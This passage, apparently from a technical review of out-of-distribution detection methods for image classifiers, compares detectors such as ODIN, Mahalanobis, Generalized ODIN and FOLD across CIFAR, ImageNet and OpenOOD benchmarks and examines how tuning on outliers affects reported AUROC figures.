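|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
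| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 40.2 | 40.5 | 86.2 | 48.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 94.0 |
| | TinyImageNet | 58.9 | 47.4 | 92.4 | 51.9 | 95.0 | 90.9 | 95.8 |
| | LSUN | 66.6 | 56.3 | 96.2 | 59.2 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 26.7 | 18.9 | 70.6 | 35.3 | 82.5 | 43.3 | 77.0 |
| | TinyImageNet | 17.6 | 22.3 | 42.6 | 59.4 | 86.6 | 82.0 | 93.3 |
| | LSUN | 16.7 | 23.7 | 41.2 | 64.0 | 91.4 | 82.6 | 93.8 |
| Average | | 37.8 | 34.9 | 71.5 | 53.1 | 90.6 | 80.2 | 91.9 |

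ODIN drops by 18 points and the Mahalanobis detector by 10, but tuning on outliers doesn't explain all of this. MSP has nothing to tune, yet its scores differ by as much as 12 points between the two papers, so the networks behave differently. On two of the CIFAR-100 rows, ODIN did much better without outliers than with them.

Comparing each detector with MSP on the same network removes some of this effect. By this measure, ODIN loses 46% of its lead over MSP and the Mahalanobis detector loses 14%. Lee and colleagues' experiment with adversarial images gave similar figures, 47% and 18%, over a larger set of combinations.

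Part of ODIN's drop is probably due to the rule. Liang and colleagues reported that a CIFAR-10 DenseNet with T = 1,000 and no perturbation detected 85% of resized TinyImageNet and 90% of resized LSUN. Hsu and colleagues got 52% and 59%. Their MSP results were also lower, but only by 10 to 12 points. The rule may have produced too large a step for ODIN's score, though Hsu and colleagues don't report the step sizes. If so, the re-test understates how well ODIN can work without outliers.

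The fixed temperature also caused trouble with noise. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, ODIN detected an average of 33.3% of Gaussian noise over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 47, as would happen if it detected all the noise in one run and none in the other two. Liang and colleagues had the same problem when they fixed T at a large value.

Two rankings changed. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, ODIN had a lower AUROC than MSP on five of the six photographic outlier datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and cropped LSUN as the outliers, ODIN beat the Mahalanobis detector, detecting 53.0% of the outliers compared with 31.6%. The Mahalanobis detector stayed ahead on all six rows of the table.

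The supplement's results for ResNet-34 are less favourable to all the detectors. Over the same six combinations, the Mahalanobis detector's average falls from the published 94.4% to 68.1%, and it loses 47% of its lead over MSP instead of 14%. SVHN accounts for about three-quarters of the drop. DeConf-C averages 78.4%. Hsu and colleagues say that the original Mahalanobis detector does "slightly better" than DeConf-C on this network. That is fair for AUROC, where the gap is mostly a few points, but the gap at the 95% threshold is 16 points.

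Generalized ODIN also reports results on DomainNet, a collection of larger images in 345 classes and several styles. The network learned 173 classes from photographs. With photographs of the remaining classes as the outliers, MSP had the best AUROC at 75.1%, compared with 69.9% for ODIN, 69.8% for DeConf-C and 53.6% for the Mahalanobis detector. DeConf-C beat MSP when the outliers were sketches, infographics or quick drawings, including those of the 173 known classes. If a classifier is meant to recognise sketches of the classes it knows, flagging them as outliers is a mistake.

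### The cosine detector

Techapanurak and colleagues use the probabilities

p_i = exp(s · cos θ_i) / Σ_j exp(s · cos θ_j)

where θ_i is the angle between the image's feature vector and the weight vector of class i. The largest cosine is the score. There is no perturbation, and the network computes the scale s from the features:

s = exp(BN(w · f + b))

BN is batch normalisation, which standardises a quantity over each batch of training images and then applies a learned scale and shift.

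This is very close to DeConf-C, whose logit is the cosine divided by g. The branch for g passes a similar quantity u through a sigmoid, so 1/g = 1 + exp(−u). Because the network learns u, its sign is arbitrary, and the two scales differ only by the constant 1. Both groups also exempt the class weights from weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Hsu and colleagues cite the cosine detector as concurrent work. The main difference is the perturbation.

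*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, the 2019 preprint, shows why the scale should be learned. A fixed scale would be another constant to tune, and detection is sensitive to its value. With resized TinyImageNet as the outliers, the best of four fixed scales was 32 for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and 64 for one trained on CIFAR-100. A scale of 64 on CIFAR-10 lowered AUROC from 96.5% to 87.1%.

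Without a perturbation, the detector needs only one ordinary run through the network. On the DenseNet, a batch of 128 images took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.19 for ODIN and 0.67 for the Mahalanobis detector. The new layer slightly reduces classification accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the Wide ResNet's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 78.5%, about the same drop as with DeConf-C on the ResNet-34 (78.5% to 75.8%). Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping a standard network for classification and using the cosine network only for detection, which requires running both.

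### The right outliers against the wrong ones

The cosine paper's re-test is better because it changes only the tuning. Techapanurak and colleagues trained a DenseNet and a Wide ResNet on each CIFAR dataset, five times each. They first tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on images from the same outlier dataset they tested on, then repeated the test with constants chosen on each of the other outlier datasets in turn. MSP's figures are identical in both sets of results, so the networks must be the same.

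The next table averages the AUROC figures in the supplement over ten outlier datasets for CIFAR-10 and eleven for CIFAR-100. They include scenes, house numbers, food, handwritten digits and clothing. Noise is left out of the test datasets, though not out of the tuning datasets. (The preprint describes the rows of its detailed results as tuning datasets, but MSP's figures show that they are test datasets.)

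| Network and ID data | MSP | ODIN, same dataset | ODIN, other datasets | Mahalanobis, same dataset | Mahalanobis, other datasets | Mahalanobis, FGSM | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.2 | 97.2 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 89.5 | 94.8 | 98.5 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 79.9 | 91.1 | 87.7 | 92.9 | 73.6 | 89.6 | 95.9 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 98.2 |
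| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.1 | 90.0 | 86.9 | 96.3 | 86.9 | 93.3 | 94.9 |
| Average | 86.6 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 95.9 | 86.6 | 93.3 | 96.8 |

With cross-dataset tuning, the Mahalanobis detector loses its entire average lead over MSP, while ODIN loses 41% of its smaller lead. The Mahalanobis detector beats ODIN on three of the four networks with same-dataset tuning. With cross-dataset tuning, it clearly beats ODIN on only one, ties with it on another, and falls below even MSP on both DenseNets.

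The cosine detector has nothing to tune, so its results are the same under same-dataset and cross-dataset tuning. Under same-dataset tuning, it loses to the Mahalanobis detector only on the CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet. Under cross-dataset tuning, it has the highest average on all four networks and the highest AUROC on 38 of the 42 individual tests.

The averages make cross-dataset tuning look somewhat worse than it would be for a sensible user, because they include unlikely choices such as tuning on handwritten digits when expecting unfamiliar colour photographs. For detecting resized TinyImageNet on the CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet, the preprint found that iSUN, resized LSUN and Gaussian noise were among the best datasets for tuning the Mahalanobis detector. For detecting pictures of clothing, MNIST and notMNIST were best.

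Tuning on FGSM images was much safer, as it had been in the test by Kamoi and Kobayashi. The Mahalanobis detector averaged 93.3% when tuned this way, 2.6 points below same-dataset tuning. The supplement still describes these results as similarly unstable, with some justification, since the FGSM-tuned detector was worse than MSP on all four networks when the outliers came from Food-101, a set of food photographs. Tuning isn't the only problem there, because the detector was also worse than MSP on both DenseNets when tuned on Food-101 itself.

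Techapanurak and colleagues also found a black frame, two pixels wide, around every cropped image that Liang and colleagues had released and many later papers had used. They removed it for their main results (the table above uses the corrected images) and wrote that the frame would make detection easier "without a doubt". It did for ODIN, but the Mahalanobis detector usually did worse with the frame. On the CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet, with same-dataset tuning, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on cropped LSUN was 80.5% with the frame and 91.1% without it. The cosine detector's AUROC changed less, from 96.1% to 94.9%.

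### Whether outliers really played no part

Published accounts differ on whether *Generalized ODIN* was tuned on outliers. Zhang and colleagues list it, along with ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, among earlier works that set hyperparameters on ID and outlier test samples. Hsu and colleagues, who proposed the method, say that they chose ε on ID validation images alone, and the formula for their rule contains no outlier term. Noh (2023), in *Simple and Effective Out of Distribution Detection via Cosine based Softmax Loss*, writes that Liang and Lee tuned on given outliers while Hsu used validation samples.

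The criticism is right about the ID validation images, which Hsu and colleagues used both to choose ε and to compute the detection results. This is poor practice, but the effect on the results should be tiny. The rule chooses ε from six candidates by averaging over many images, so a fresh set of ID images would most likely give the same value. The paper's own account of how outliers influenced the constants is accurate, unlike the list in OpenOOD v1.5.

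Outliers did influence the design. Hsu and colleagues say they featured DeConf-C because it was the most robust version in their analysis, which averages results over the same eight outlier datasets as the benchmark. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the average AUROC over the six photographic datasets was 97.4% for DeConf-C, 95.3% for DeConf-E and 85.5% for DeConf-I. ODIN without outliers got 90.3%, so DeConf-I did worse than the method it was meant to improve. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, DeConf-I did better than DeConf-C, with 98.3% against 97.1%. A developer without any outliers would have had no obvious way to choose between the versions.

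Hsu and colleagues support the suggestion to halve ε by saying that it consistently improves or maintains performance for several detectors. They could only know this, too, from testing on outliers.

The cosine detector's design also depended on detection results. According to the preprint, the formula for s worked best among several. The preprint then compares versions of the last layer on resized TinyImageNet, one of the test datasets. For CIFAR-100, the final design reached 95.8%. Restoring weight decay on the last layer lowered this to 91.3%, and inserting an extra layer, as face-recognition systems often do, lowered it to 87.0%. The finished detector is "hyperparameter-free", but designing it involved choices that changed the result by up to 8.8 points.

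Still, this relies on outliers much less than same-dataset tuning does. Techapanurak and colleagues made each choice once and kept it for every outlier dataset, so the design can suit the benchmark as a whole but can't change from one test to the next. In the invented example with datasets A and B, this is like reporting setting 2 for both instead of the best setting for each. Most of the cosine detector's advantage also remains with a worse design. Even the 87.0% version was well above MSP (76.6%) and slightly above ODIN tuned on resized TinyImageNet itself (86.3%). For CIFAR-10 the margin is smaller, since the worst version with a learned scale got 89.9% and MSP got 89.2%.

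Because of the retraining, the re-tests compare scores from differently trained networks. They can't show how much of the gain over older detectors comes from the score and how much from the features the new layer produces.

Zhang and colleagues later tested *Generalized ODIN* on other collections of outliers, including four far-OOD datasets, of which Hsu and colleagues had used only SVHN. On the far-OOD data, its AUROC was 95.5% for CIFAR-10 and 85.7% for CIFAR-100, compared with 90.7% and 77.8% for MSP. The gain on small images therefore isn't just a product of the benchmark Hsu and colleagues used.

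*Generalized ODIN* did worse than MSP on larger images that resemble the training data (near-OOD data). It got 77.3% for a 200-class version of ImageNet and 70.8% for the full 1,000 classes, compared with 83.3% and 76.0% for MSP. Results on the DomainNet photographs had already shown signs of this weakness in 2020, but Hsu and colleagues compared their three designs only on networks trained on small images.

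## OpenOOD: one fixed validation set for every detector

*Generalized ODIN* and the cosine detector avoid tuning on outliers, but many other detectors have constants to set. OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark on which Zhang and colleagues tested *Generalized ODIN*, lets developers set these constants using real outliers. The outliers are the same for every detector and separate from the test images. The project's online leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers more than 35 methods and their combinations.

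### The splits and the tuning rule

Zhang and colleagues set aside two small groups of images for tuning, one of ID images and one of outliers. They remove the ID images from the usual ID test set, so no image is used for both tuning and testing. The tuning outliers must not share any classes with the test outliers.

| ID data | ID images for tuning / testing | Outliers for tuning | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
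|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 / 9,000 | 1,000 images from 20 TinyImageNet classes | CIFAR-100, other TinyImageNet classes | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 / 9,000 | the same 1,000 images | CIFAR-10, other TinyImageNet classes | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet | 5,000 / 45,000 | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, the rest of OpenImage-O |

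OpenImage-O is a varied selection of photographs from Open Images, a web collection. iNaturalist contains plants and animals, and SSB-hard contains 49,000 pictures from 980 classes of a larger version of ImageNet. A fourth benchmark, for a network trained on 200 of the ImageNet classes, uses the same outlier datasets as the ImageNet benchmark.

For a detector that works on an already trained network, the software tries a list of settings on the tuning images, keeps the one with the highest AUROC, and uses it on every test set in the row. In the invented example with outlier datasets A and B, the detector would use the same setting for both, chosen using images from neither dataset, so the average would describe a single usable detector.

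The class rule is clearest for TinyImageNet, where the test leaves out 20 whole classes. For OpenImage-O, Zhang and colleagues give the number of images but don't list the classes, so it is harder to tell how they applied the rule.

The tuning outliers are also near-OOD for the CIFAR networks (TinyImageNet) but far-OOD for ImageNet (OpenImage-O). A detector whose best constants differ between near and far outliers will therefore be tuned for near outliers on CIFAR and for far outliers on ImageNet. Using the same tuning dataset for every detector doesn't remove the dependence on that dataset that Mondal and colleagues found.

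### Where the older detectors stand

The table gives AUROC in percent. It includes the single-layer Mahalanobis detector now in common use and a multi-layer version like the one from 2018.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | far | CIFAR-100 near | far | ImageNet-200 near | far | ImageNet near | far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 79.9 | 79.3 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
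| Mahalanobis, single layer | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mahalanobis, multi-layer | 60.4 | 73.9 | 46.3 | 66.0 | 54.3 | 69.3 | 49.7 | 67.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 86.4 |

ODIN beats MSP on far-OOD data in three of the four benchmarks, but never on near-OOD data. The single-layer Mahalanobis detector loses to MSP in every column. The multi-layer version does even worse, scoring close to or below chance on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In 2018, the multi-layer detector beat ODIN on all 18 combinations that Lee and colleagues tried.

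These figures are still current, and Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) reprint them as the baselines for a new detector in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Averaged over the four benchmarks, AUROC is 84.4% for MSP, 84.1% for ODIN and 72.5% for the single-layer Mahalanobis detector. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which has no constant to tune, reaches 85.5%.

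Inflated scores in 2018 don't explain the whole fall since then, because the test outliers are mostly different and often harder, and the networks differ too. One combination, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, allows a closer comparison, with a 34-layer ResNet in 2018 and an 18-layer one in OpenOOD. The two scores with nothing tuned on outliers changed little, with MSP going from 89.9% to 91.5% and the single-layer Mahalanobis distance from 93.9% to 91.2%. ODIN, which Lee and colleagues had tuned on SVHN, fell 12 points, from 96.7% to 84.6%.

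Even that drop may overstate ODIN's dependence on familiar outliers. MSP is ODIN with T = 1 and ε = 0, and it beats ODIN by 5 points on the TinyImageNet test images. The tuning images come from the same dataset, so a search that included MSP's setting should have found one at least as good as MSP on them. The search probably left that setting out. A fixed validation set makes the choice between settings fair, but people still have to decide which settings to include.

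The results also depend on the network. Park and colleagues ran detectors on four other ImageNet networks. The single-layer Mahalanobis detector averaged 73.1%, compared with 83.3% for MSP, but it scored slightly higher than MSP on one of the four, a RegNet (88.3% against 88.1%).

### New classes from a familiar source

Park and colleagues follow the same splits and write that their final test results therefore "remain strictly unbiased". That claim is too strong, because TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O each supply both the tuning images and different images for testing. Holding out 20 classes doesn't hide traits that all TinyImageNet images share, such as their resolution.

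If tuning on some TinyImageNet classes gave a detector an unfair advantage on other TinyImageNet classes, its lead over MSP should be larger there than on other test sets. As a rough check, the table shows AUROC on individual test sets for ODIN and for FOLD, the detector that Park and colleagues introduced and tuned on the fixed split.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10: MSP | ODIN | FOLD | CIFAR-100: MSP | ODIN |
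|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 88.9 | 83.6 | 91.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 87.2 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| MNIST | 92.6 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 76.1 | 83.8 |
| SVHN | 91.5 | 84.6 | 91.6 | 78.4 | 74.5 |
| Textures | 89.9 | 86.9 | 93.8 | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| Places365 | 88.9 | 85.1 | 93.5 | 79.2 | 79.5 |

There is no such advantage. The best comparison for TinyImageNet is the other CIFAR dataset, because it is also near-OOD data. On the CIFAR-10 network, ODIN trails MSP by 5.3 points on TinyImageNet and 5.0 on CIFAR-100. On the CIFAR-100 network, the gaps are 0.4 points on TinyImageNet and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. FOLD leads MSP by 3.0 points on TinyImageNet and by an average of 2.6 on the other five datasets.

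The result is the same on OpenImage-O. *RankOOD* (2025) reports FPR95, in OpenOOD's reversed sense, for the 200-class ImageNet network. ODIN beat MSP on iNaturalist (22.4% against 26.5%) and Textures (43.0% against 44.6%), but it lost on OpenImage-O, the source of ODIN's tuning images (37.3% against 35.2%).

So the shared source seems harmless for detectors with one or two constants, and Lee and Kang likewise found no inflation from a single constant tuned on the fixed split. The same can't be said of detectors that can learn more from outliers. OpenOOD also supplies outliers for training. For the CIFAR networks, these are pictures from 597 ImageNet classes that appear in neither the CIFAR datasets nor the outlier test sets. Outlier Exposure, which trains on these pictures, raised AUROC on the CIFAR-100 network by 8.0 points on near-OOD data but only 3.7 on far-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues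 attribute the near-OOD result to the resemblance between the training outliers and TinyImageNet.

*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) adapts cross-validation for testing outlier detectors. Ordinary cross-validation splits the data into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats until each part has been the test set once. DCV-ROOD splits the ID images so that every part contains every class in proportion, but it keeps each outlier class whole, so that a detector trained on outliers is never tested on a class it was trained on. Where the classes form a hierarchy, as in CIFAR-100 with its 20 groups of related classes, every group contributes to both the ID data and the outliers. Otherwise a dog classifier might have to reject only birds, which is too easy.

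DCV-ROOD is meant to estimate performance reliably with a modest amount of computation, not to choose constants. As a reference, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues repeated random splits 100 times for eight detectors on 11 combinations of ID data and outliers. They then ran DCV-ROOD ten times and counted how often it found the same significant differences between detectors. It did so in an average of 9.86 of the ten runs on the best measure and 8.0 on the worst.

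In its reference results, OpenOOD scored each detector before and after training the network on outliers, with separate outlier classes for the test. The table shows results for the energy score, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. Each figure is the share of test outliers caught when the detector wrongly flags 5% of in-distribution (ID) images.

| ID data | Outliers | Before outlier training | After |
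|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 33.0 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 60.7 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 69.3 | 71.7 |
| Some CIFAR-100 classes | Other CIFAR-100 classes | 34.1 | 35.9 |

After the CIFAR-100 network was trained on some TinyImageNet classes, all eight detectors caught at least 97% of the outliers from other TinyImageNet classes, up from 46% at best. But when the ID data and the outliers both came from CIFAR-100, training on some outlier classes barely helped with others. Gains were also small between the two CIFAR datasets, which come from one collection of web pictures. Most likely, the network learned to recognise TinyImageNet, perhaps from its sharper pictures (64 pixels wide instead of 32), and learned little about unfamiliar classes in general. Splitting by class is therefore not enough for a method that trains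 on outliers, although a method that only chooses one constant from a short list can learn far less about the dataset.

### Whether to tune on labelled outliers at all

The best argument for a labelled validation set comes from the neighbouring field of anomaly detection, which looks for odd records in tables of data, usually without labels. Researchers in that field disagree about constants too. In a 2021 workshop paper, *The Effect of Hyperparameter Tuning on the Comparative Evaluation*, Soenen, Van Wolputte and colleagues criticised the two usual practices for setting them.

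Many papers run every method with default constants. This penalises methods whose results depend heavily on their constants, and it assumes that users won't try to improve on the defaults. Different implementations have different defaults, often of unknown origin, and a new method has none until its developers pick them. If an old default came from datasets also used in the test, the method has a hidden advantage.

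Other papers report the best result from any setting on the test data. Soenen and colleagues call this unsound because no user could know which setting that is. It also favors methods with many settings. Their search covered 20 settings for one of their six detectors and 4,320 for another. Some of their 16 datasets have only ten anomalies, so the best of 4,320 results on one of those datasets will depend a good deal on luck.

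They propose choosing the constants on a small labelled sample and testing on the rest. To work out how small it can be, they consider a detector that guesses. With V labelled examples, of which a fraction γ are anomalies, its AUROC is roughly normally distributed around 50% with variance

(V + 1) / (12 γ(1 − γ) V²)

With 100 examples and five anomalies, the AUROC of random guessing has a standard deviation of 13 points, so a detector needs an AUROC of about 72% before we can rule out guessing at the usual 5% level. With OpenOOD's 1,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers, the standard deviation is 1.3 points and 52% is enough, so sampling error is not the weak point of its validation set.

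A default setting can be unfair to a detector, as FOLD's results show. FOLD divides an image's feature vector by its length raised to a power α, as Janiak and colleagues do for the Mahalanobis distance, and then measures how sharply the energy score curves as the features change. Outliers tend to give more curvature. On CIFAR-10, α = 1 gives an average AUROC of 92.5%, the best in the search. On the 200-class ImageNet network it gives 62.2%, while the value chosen on the validation outliers gives 88.7%. Using the CIFAR-10 value as a default would have made FOLD seem not to work on larger images.

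However, this argument only partly applies to OOD detection. Soenen and colleagues propose using labelled anomalies from the same dataset as the test anomalies, which is same-dataset tuning. This suits a bank that can label some of last month's fraud, but Park and colleagues object that using validation outliers in OOD detection assumes prior knowledge of the outliers the detector will face.

The objection is more serious for some constants than for others. FOLD's α depends strongly on the ID data, so almost any reasonable outliers might give a usable value. ODIN's ε depends more on the outliers, so an unrepresentative validation set can lead to a poor choice.

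Park and colleagues tested their objection with AutoFOLD, a version of FOLD that chooses α from ID images alone. It deletes the logit of each image's correct class, treats the result as an artificial outlier, and picks the α that best separates these outliers from the original images. On CIFAR-10 its results are identical to FOLD's. Over the four benchmarks, average AUROC falls from 87.2% to 86.2%, a loss of about a third of FOLD's lead over MSP, and most of the drop is on CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet. They call the two methods comparable, which is fair for the average. But a simple nearest-neighbour detector also gets 86.2% on the same benchmarks, so FOLD loses its lead over that detector when it is tuned without validation outliers.

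### Rankings that change with the outliers

If different scores suit different outliers, no protocol for choosing constants produces a stable ranking. Tajwar and colleagues had argued this in 2021, using 16 pairs of ID and outlier datasets. With fixed constants, ODIN beat MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, but its average AUROC was only 0.1 points higher because a few large losses nearly cancelled many small wins. ODIN's apparent advantage therefore depends on whether a paper counts wins or averages AUROC.

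The amount of training data could also reverse a ranking. The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on most pairs with all the training data, but ODIN won on 13 of the 16 pairs with a tenth of it, and still won on 10 when both detectors' constants were chosen on the test outliers.

Two toy examples in the same paper show why no score can be best on all outliers. Each has two classes of points on a plane. In the first, the outliers lie far from all the training points and far from the line that separates the classes. A classifier is most confident far from that line, so MSP scores every outlier above every ID point and gets an AUROC of 0%, while a detector based on the distance to the nearest training point gets 100%. In the second, the outliers lie close to the line, near a few stray training points. MSP gets 100%, but the distance detector gets only 32.5% because of the stray points. Tajwar and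 colleagues conclude that the general problem is too broad and that researchers should study more specific kinds of outlier.

OpenOOD shows the same pattern with far more methods. ASH deletes most of a network's late activations before computing the logits. It has the best far-OOD result on ImageNet among the methods applied to an unmodified network (95.7%), but gets 78.5% on CIFAR-10, well below MSP. Nearest neighbours does very well on CIFAR-10 but falls below MSP on near-OOD data for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear winner partly to inconsistent evaluation. That may explain why developers optimised their methods for different datasets, but not why the ranking changes within OpenOOD, which evaluates every method the same way.

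### What recent papers do

Many papers from 2025 and 2026 set their constants on OpenOOD's fixed validation split, but not all do. The FOLD paper, for example, tries ten values of α on OpenOOD's validation outliers. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also reports its CIFAR results under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol.

Other developers keep OpenOOD's test sets but get rid of the tuned constants. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort the numbers in an image's feature vector by size and replace each with the average ID value at that rank. The network then computes the logits from the altered features. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, this method gets an average AUROC of 86.6%, less than the 90.4% of SCALE, which multiplies the features by a factor that depends on a tuned percentile. On ConvNeXt-B, a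 newer network, it gets 84.9% and SCALE gets 65.2%. Guglielmo and Masana trace SCALE's failure to negative feature values, which its formula doesn't allow for, so choosing the percentile on a validation set can't fix the problem.

Detectors built on vision-language models often use the same settings for every dataset. Models such as CLIP match images with text, so a detector can compare a picture with the names of the known classes. *FA* (2025) sets its main constant to 3 for every dataset and compares its detector mainly with methods that use no real outliers. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) fixes both of its temperatures at 1.

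Even a fixed constant can be chosen using test results. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) plots ImageNet results for a range of values of three constants and finds little sensitivity. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly analyzes two constants, and tests on iNaturalist, Textures and two scene collections instead of OpenOOD's test sets. A developer who picked the defaults from such a plot would be tuning on the test data, though with one setting for all the outlier datasets. If the results are insensitive to the constants, this tuning would improve them very little.

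Researchers who still make choices separately for each test set mostly have a reason, as with the medical artefacts in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* and the rival detectors in Lee and Kang. In one comparison, Rozumnyi and colleagues choose even the detector this way, reporting the best of 21 for each dataset and metric. On SSB-hard, ViM has the lowest FPR95, at 33.1%. On a hand-cleaned sample of the same dataset, the energy score has the lowest FPR95, at 24.0%, but Mahalanobis++ has the highest AUROC. The comparison is meant to show how much mislabelled pictures distort a benchmark, and its results are labelled as the best of 21, but no single detector achieves all of them.

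## Tuning on held-out training classes, noise or adversarial images

OpenOOD's validation split gives every developer the same real outliers, but someone with a new classifier may not have any. AutoFOLD works without them by deleting a logit, which only imitates an unfamiliar class. Mondal and colleagues make some of the training classes unfamiliar by training a new network without them, then tune the detector to flag images from those classes. They compare this with using pure noise or adversarially altered ID images as outliers, which takes less computation.

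### Removing classes from the training set

The procedure works for any detector with constants φ and any training set with n classes.

1. Choose a number M, remove M classes at random, and train a network on the remaining n − M.
2. Draw several tuning sets, each with equal numbers of images from the kept and the removed classes.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with other random choices of M classes.
4. Search for the φ with the best average AUROC over all these networks and tuning sets.
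5. Do the same for other values of M. Test each resulting φ on freshly drawn tuning sets, and keep the one with the best average.
6. Use that φ with the original network, which has learned all n classes.

With N networks and S tuning sets per network, the average in step 4 is

A(φ | M) = (1/N) Σ_i (1/S) Σ_j AUROC(φ; network i, tuning set j)

Mondal and colleagues call this average a loss, but their algorithms maximise it. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new setting to try with a statistical model fitted to the results so far.

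For CIFAR-10, M runs from 1 to 5, with ten random choices of classes for each value, so the procedure trains 50 networks. With M = 2, one network might learn every class except cats and trucks, which the detector then has to flag. Cats are probably harder to flag than trucks because they resemble dogs, which the network was trained on. Averaging over ten networks avoids choosing constants that suit only one pair of classes.

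The removed images are outliers only for the retrained networks, so this is outlier-free tuning. It relies on a conjecture that a detector tuned on such hard cases will also catch outliers that are further away. There was already some reason to doubt this, because in tests by Tajwar and colleagues, ODIN's best constants for near-OOD data were wrong for far-OOD data.

### Noise and adversarial images

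Noise tuning was already common for ImageNet detectors. One example is ReAct (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021), which is based on the observation that outliers often produce a few unusually large features. ReAct replaces each feature z in the penultimate layer with min(z, c), where c is a percentile of the in-distribution features, and computes the energy score from the result. Sun and colleagues tried seven percentiles on images of Gaussian noise and chose the 90th.

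On four real outlier datasets, the chosen 90th percentile also gave the lowest average FPR95 of the seven, 31.4%, compared with 58.4% without a cap. The 85th and 95th percentiles gave 34.1% and 35.4%, but the 65th gave 74.6%.

Noise also worked for tuning DICE, a detector that keeps only the most important weights in the last layer. In *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023), noise tuning on ImageNet selected a sparsity of 0.7, which gave an FPR95 of 34.8% on real outliers. The best sparsity, 0.5, gave 34.6%. This was an easy test, since a sparsity of 0.3 gave nearly the same result, 34.7%.

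Lee and colleagues tuned on FGSM images in 2018, and *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* used only adversarial images to tune the older detectors it tested. *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* (2021) tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on a mixture of noise and damaged ID images, much like the validation outliers for Outlier Exposure. Given this work, Mondal and colleagues are not quite right to describe Gaussian noise as the only earlier attempt they know of to tune without a chosen outlier dataset, or to say that adversarial tuning is not in the OOD detection literature.

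Both substitutes have a constant to set. For noise it is the standard deviation σ, and Mondal and colleagues try 32, 64 and 128 around a mean pixel value of 128. For FGSM it is the step size, and they try 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. Earlier researchers had usually picked such values by hand. Mondal and colleagues choose them the same way they choose M. They tune the detector at each level, test it on fresh images of the same kind, and keep the level with the best AUROC.

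This rule has a weakness, because each level is a different task. If a tuned detector separates noise with σ = 128 perfectly and noise with σ = 32 only 95% of the time, the rule picks 128, even if tuning on σ = 32 would have given better constants. The same applies to M. The comparison may therefore understate how well tuning works with noise and FGSM images, and perhaps with removed classes too.

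### Results by number of constants

The test covers five detectors that work on an already trained network.

| Detector | Constants | What they set |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | the cap on each feature |
| ASH | 1 | the share of activations to delete |
| KNN (nearest neighbours) | 1 | k, where the score is minus the distance to the k-th nearest training image |
| VRA | 3 | a lower cut-off, an upper cap and an amount to add in between |
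| PLF | 7 | the heights, slopes and breakpoints of a function made of three straight lines |

*VRA* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) extends ReAct by also setting small features to zero. The version tested here adds a constant to the middle ones too. With a cut-off of 0.5, a cap of 1.5 and an added constant of 0.3, features of 0.2, 0.9 and 4 become 0, 1.2 and 1.5. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2025) derives the best way to transform features under each of several assumptions about outliers. PLF is more flexible than VRA and approximates all of the resulting curves. All the detectors except KNN compute the energy score from the altered features.

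The next table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over OpenOOD's test sets for each network. The last column averages the five networks.

| Detector | Tuned on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, MobileNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | noise | 89.3 | 76.8 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 79.8 | 84.2 |
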